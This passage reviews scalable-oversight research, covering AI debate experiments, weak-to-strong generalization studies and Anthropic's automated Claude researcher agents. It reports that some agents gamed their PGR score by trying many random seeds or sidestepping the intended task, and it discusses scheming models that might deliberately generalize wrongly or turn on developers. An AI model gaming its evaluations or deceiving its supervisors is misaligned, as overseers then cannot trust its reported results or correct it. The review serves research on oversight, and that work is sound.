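Charlie George tried this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of a standard knowledge test and has ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to set against the right one. George trained each judge on 500 debates with the correct answers attached, trained a "blind" copy on the same questions without debates, and tested both on 1,000 new questions.

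| | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debates by GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| Debates by GPT-4o, best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.75% |

The gains of 6 and 6.75 points came without any hidden text. GPT-4o scored 79.8% after the same blind training. With that score as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) by debate is about 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4o mini, so neither judge outperformed the model it supervised.

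Without the training, GPT-3.5 did worse than the blind judge with every set of debaters. The gain also disappeared when George trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, presumably because the judges learned to ignore the arguments.

George also reported that accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. Michael questioned that trend because the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates and would do best on those. He argued that accuracy would fall with weaker debaters simply because their debates looked less like the training data. He would have found the trend more convincing if best-of-4 had also raised the Elo rating. George answered that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings, and that training a separate judge for each debater would produce much the same graph. The rating difference between ordinary and best-of-4 debaters was within the margin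 of error. George's answer addresses the ratings better than the accuracy figures, which were Michael's main concern.

### Debates about mathematics and code

Other groups looked for a capability gap in subjects where a correct answer is easy to establish. For *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (2024), Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa took 100 grade-school problems and generated a wrong answer with a matching proof for each. Seven models debated in front of four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

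Judges also seemed to favor debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 sided most often with GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama 2 model. If that holds more widely, an Elo rating partly measures how much a debater resembles its judge. The same three researchers later argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that experiments designed around debate do not carry over to other oversight methods, and proposed a common benchmark.

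A group at New York University wanted a much larger gap and recruited people who could not program (Rein 2024, *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*). They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right with the help of AI debaters or a consultant. They could also search the web, but rarely did. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

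In the first pilot, with GPT-4-Turbo, judges were right in eight of the ten debates and all ten consultancies. The model was bad at defending wrong answers. For example, one question gave the input "Hello world" to a function that counted sentences beginning with "I". The consultant, told to defend the answer 1, appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. The second pilot used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Claude refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On hard questions, the honest debater made too many mistakes.

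Rein ended the project but did not count it as evidence against debate. The experiment was supposed to simulate an AI that can fool a non-expert, and the near-perfect consultancy scores showed that these models couldn't. Rein recommended training models to be persuasive when wrong. The adversarial tests Michael prefers have the same problem, since a model assigned the wrong answer may not argue for it competently.

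### Newer models and human judges

In their 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, so debate's gains in three of five model pairings did not depend on forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single critique helped as much as a full exchange with rebuttals, consistent with DeepMind's finding about extra rounds. In the 2026 training study, however, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round was more useful when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning.

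Michael also doubted the F1 score that Elasky's team used, because it favors judges whose verdicts are evenly split. A judge that guesses "correct" half the time scores higher than one that guesses it 90% of the time, though it is no better at judging. Elasky's team recalculated the results with a statistic that is zero for any guessing judge, and the gains remained. Measured by accuracy, the gains were between 7.6 and 10.9 points for the three pairings.

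In the pairings that did not benefit, the judges checked solutions less often when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model had verified the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. In one of those pairings, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected because questions that fool the critic are harder, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, which would offer little protection against a deliberately misleading critic.

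*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested whether weak judges do better if the two models work through their disagreement together, step by step. With the weakest judge, this method was 6.3% more accurate than debate on average. With two stronger judges, debate was more accurate by 2.8% and 3.7%. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to settle an argument, though the method again relies on both models trying to reach the right conclusion.

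Most of these studies used model judges as cheap substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared the two directly. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Judges gave an answer, read the debate and answered again. The model judges in the table started without assigned beliefs.

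| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Accuracy did not improve among people who heard a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But they had started ten points above the debate group, so the two changes are hard to compare. The human judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

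The title is too sweeping about the models. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did too when the researchers instructed judges to hold particular beliefs beforehand. Most of the models in the table also started with far less room to improve than the people. The clearest failure was Gemma 3 4B, which finished slightly below chance. Its predecessor, Gemma 7B, had also done worse after debates in the DeepMind study when no text was hidden.

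## Follow-ups to weak-to-strong generalization

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgments. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens if those judgments stay poor and a stronger model trains on them. The strong model might copy the supervisor's mistakes. But a model that can write complicated code probably has some knowledge of whether the code does what the user wanted, and the supervisor's judgments would then only have to bring out that knowledge.

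### Training on a weak model's labels

The researchers first fine-tune a small language model, the weak supervisor, on a task using correct labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct labels. For the PGR, the supervisor's score is the weak baseline and the second copy's score is the ceiling.

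Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and on reward modeling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer.

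| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess | From near zero to above 40%, lower for wider gaps | Going through a chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

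No method worked on all three tasks. The low figure for reward modeling is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on that task and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### Why a perfect student would fail

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of new questions correctly. A student that learned to predict the supervisor's labels perfectly would also be right 70% of the time, and its PGR would be zero. The student would have learned the supervisor's systematic errors and would repeat them on new questions, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorizes its training examples.

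Burns and colleagues saw this beginning to happen. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The auxiliary confidence loss counters the copying by rewarding the student for trusting its own judgment. In its simplest form it is

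$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the weak label and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's opinion counts. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a statement that the supervisor thinks is 30% likely to be true and the student thinks is 90% likely. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 30%. With the confidence loss, the target is halfway between 30% and 100%, or 65%, so the student can go on disagreeing with its teacher.

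The loss also strengthens the student's confident mistakes, so it helps only if the student understands the task better than the supervisor does. This fits the results, since the loss helped most when the largest students had the weakest supervisors, and it slightly hurt smaller students.

*Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by EleutherAI, a research group that works with open-source models, repeated the original language experiments. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was nearly perfect, leaving no meaningful gap to measure.

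EleutherAI's attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. It twice had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this gave no consistent gain. It also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the strong model's internal activations. Using the probes to answer questions, discard suspicious labels or replace the labels worked worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This hardly contradicts OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a size range where the loss also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments.

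EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, any remaining gap to the ceiling comes from what the ceiling model learned from the correct labels. The group concluded that results vary so much between datasets that developers would need some labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment, just to check whether a model had generalized in the right direction.

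### Good labels for easy questions

People can give reliable labels for questions they can answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. Their main model was Llama 2 70B, and the questions ranged from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics. In many experiments, "training" meant including at most ten examples in the prompt. Easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave.

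Easy data could even be better than hard data. For example, if hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gives better results once about 10% of its labels are wrong.

Hase and colleagues measured improvement from the strong model's score without any examples, rather than from the weak supervisor's score as Burns and colleagues did. The strong model may already be far better than a trained weak model before it sees any examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%. If training on weak labels brings the strong model to 76%, PGR is 0.8, although the model gained only a fifth of what training could add.

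Some later methods use no teacher. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe one such algorithm, internal coherence maximization, which generates labels without supervision. On several datasets, base models trained on these labels were about as accurate as models trained on correct labels.

Easy data works less well as the jump in difficulty grows. On college science questions, the share of the gap recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues could test only questions with known answers, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of those answers in pretraining.

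In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods more demanding tests. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted statements by political leaning, although the researchers had prompted for truth. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. No method reliably passed all the tests.

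Their easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparisons of numbers, so it had to generalize further than a model going from school science to college science. They did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that its confidence losses resemble the unsupervised methods they tested. If such a method failed in real use, there might be no correct labels to reveal the failure.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

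Burns and colleagues assume that good labels for hard questions don't exist. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that a more typical problem will be the human time needed to produce them. People could understand almost any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the AI will take too many actions for them to do this every time. Reviewing an AI's changes to a large codebase is an example. On this view, oversight methods should get more accuracy out of each hour of human work.

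If that is right, the developer has to choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. Shlegeris asked for research on this tradeoff and on how it changes with model size. He thought larger models might learn so efficiently that developers should buy far fewer labels than they do today and pay much more for each.

Mallen and Belrose took up the question in October 2024 in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small model at $0.10, then trained Llama 3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets, when the prompt also included two examples.

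| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels from the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 88% | 0% |

At $257, a mixture of 90% weak labels splits the money about evenly between the two kinds of label. At $1,025, the weak labels take only about 4% of the budget. The cheap labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and after that, additional money is better spent on correct labels. The two example questions in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points for the same money, while the confidence loss again had little effect.

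Larger models needed fewer labels, as Shlegeris had guessed. Between 256 and 1,024 correct examples elicited most of Llama 3 70B's ability on a general-knowledge test, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only ten examples. Mallen and Belrose treat this result as weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the model's earlier training may partly explain it.

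A commenter on Mallen's LessWrong post called the paper a great first attempt but did not think it settled the questions. They wanted more methods, models trained in comparable ways at every size, and harder data, such as preferences between attempts at difficult agentic tasks. They also suggested human labelers, in case people's errors differ from those of a weak model. Mallen and Belrose point out that they tested only yes-or-no classification and couldn't measure accuracy above 99%, which high-stakes uses may require.

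### What the analogy leaves out

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment may be too easy. One is that a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating a small language model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but that trend might reverse if the errors were human.

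The other problem is that GPT-4's pretraining data included examples of people answering questions much like those in the tests. A superhuman model's data might contain no such examples of its most important abilities, which could make those abilities harder to bring out.

They partly addressed the second problem with an image experiment, in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a model that had learned about images without ever seeing a category label. The student still did much better than AlexNet. For the first problem, they proposed a test in which third-graders would supervise a strong model.

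In January 2025 a Forum user posting as "cloud" asked *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?* The original paper introduced the set-up as a model of humans supervising superhuman AI, but later writers and an appendix to the paper treated it as a method to use alongside scalable oversight, often without saying what the method was. The only person who replied called it a research area and a phenomenon, which would become a technique once someone specified how people give the demonstrations and how the model learns from them. The replier also thought people should eventually be the weak teachers. This seems right, since a student beating its teacher is a finding, although the confidence loss is a technique.

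Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) argued for combining the two approaches in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published within days of OpenAI's paper. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, and weak-to-strong methods make the student learn better from a supervisor who is still too weak. They thought researchers should treat both as one research direction and compare methods from each. In one of their proposals, a person chooses between two answers after asking the model to criticize them, and a reward model is then trained only on the choices the person was confident about.

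They also questioned whether training has to go from easy tasks to hard ones. Work in some fields, such as cryptography, may be as difficult as AI safety research but much easier to check. Developers could train a model on that work with reliable labels and hope that its good behavior carries over to safety research.

All of this assumes the model isn't working against its supervisors. Jan Leike, a coauthor of the OpenAI paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using the method on questions nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization." He thought a superhuman model would probably know when its developers were taking that leap, and that this would be a natural point for it to turn on them. Mallen raised a related worry that a scheming model, which deliberately deceives its developers, might more naturally generalize the wrong way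 on purpose than show the behavior the labels are meant to bring out.

In response, Leike proposed using weak-to-strong training mainly to check other methods. Developers could train a model through debate, for example, and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on human labels. Each additional check makes it harder for a model to lie consistently.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed testing a weak-to-strong method by having one team train copies of the model to sabotage it, while the method's designers try to show that it still works. This test may be unfair to methods that read a model's internal activations, because the saboteurs would have to shape those activations in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. The researchers did not see how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but they did not think this ruled out the approach.

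### Letting debate improve the labels

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had noted that combining the approaches is difficult in practice because a supervisor as weak as OpenAI's smallest models can't follow instructions, let alone judge a debate. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) got around this by adding two auxiliary models that argue for and against each proposed answer to a science question. After several rounds, the weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and the strong model trains on the labels.

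*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2025) also combines debate with weak-to-strong training, using debate to improve the weak supervision before the strong model trains on it. The main uncertainty from the DeepMind study applies to such methods too, since it is unclear whether a weak judge gains anything from a debate when it can read the same text as the debaters. Errors that the debate doesn't correct end up in the labels, and the strong model must still avoid copying them.

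### Claude agents work on the problem

Few people have worked on weak-to-strong generalization. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an attempt to have AI do this research. Two of the researchers involved, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the OpenAI paper.

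Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR of a small pair of models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, similar to the reward modeling that had produced poor results in 2023. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. When the researchers didn't give each agent a different starting idea, the agents soon settled on similar methods and made much less progress.

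*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the agents' methods. One that reached 0.93 searches the strong model's activations for a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it. It then adjusts the strong model so that its preferences are confident and don't change when the two responses swap places. Like OpenAI's confidence loss, this method relies on information already in the strong model.

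The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, tuning only their settings. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It depends on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poorer on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a half-point gain, which is within the noise. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the method used in the trial the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform on a large model. Wen and colleagues attribute the trial's result to the base model's preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that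 a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

The agents also had an advantage that supervisors of a superhuman model would lack. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR score calculated from those labels. The score is the reliable check EleutherAI had said the method needs, and some agents exploited it by trying many random seeds and keeping those that happened to score well. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks.

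Some agents avoided the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers found and disqualified these entries, and Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.
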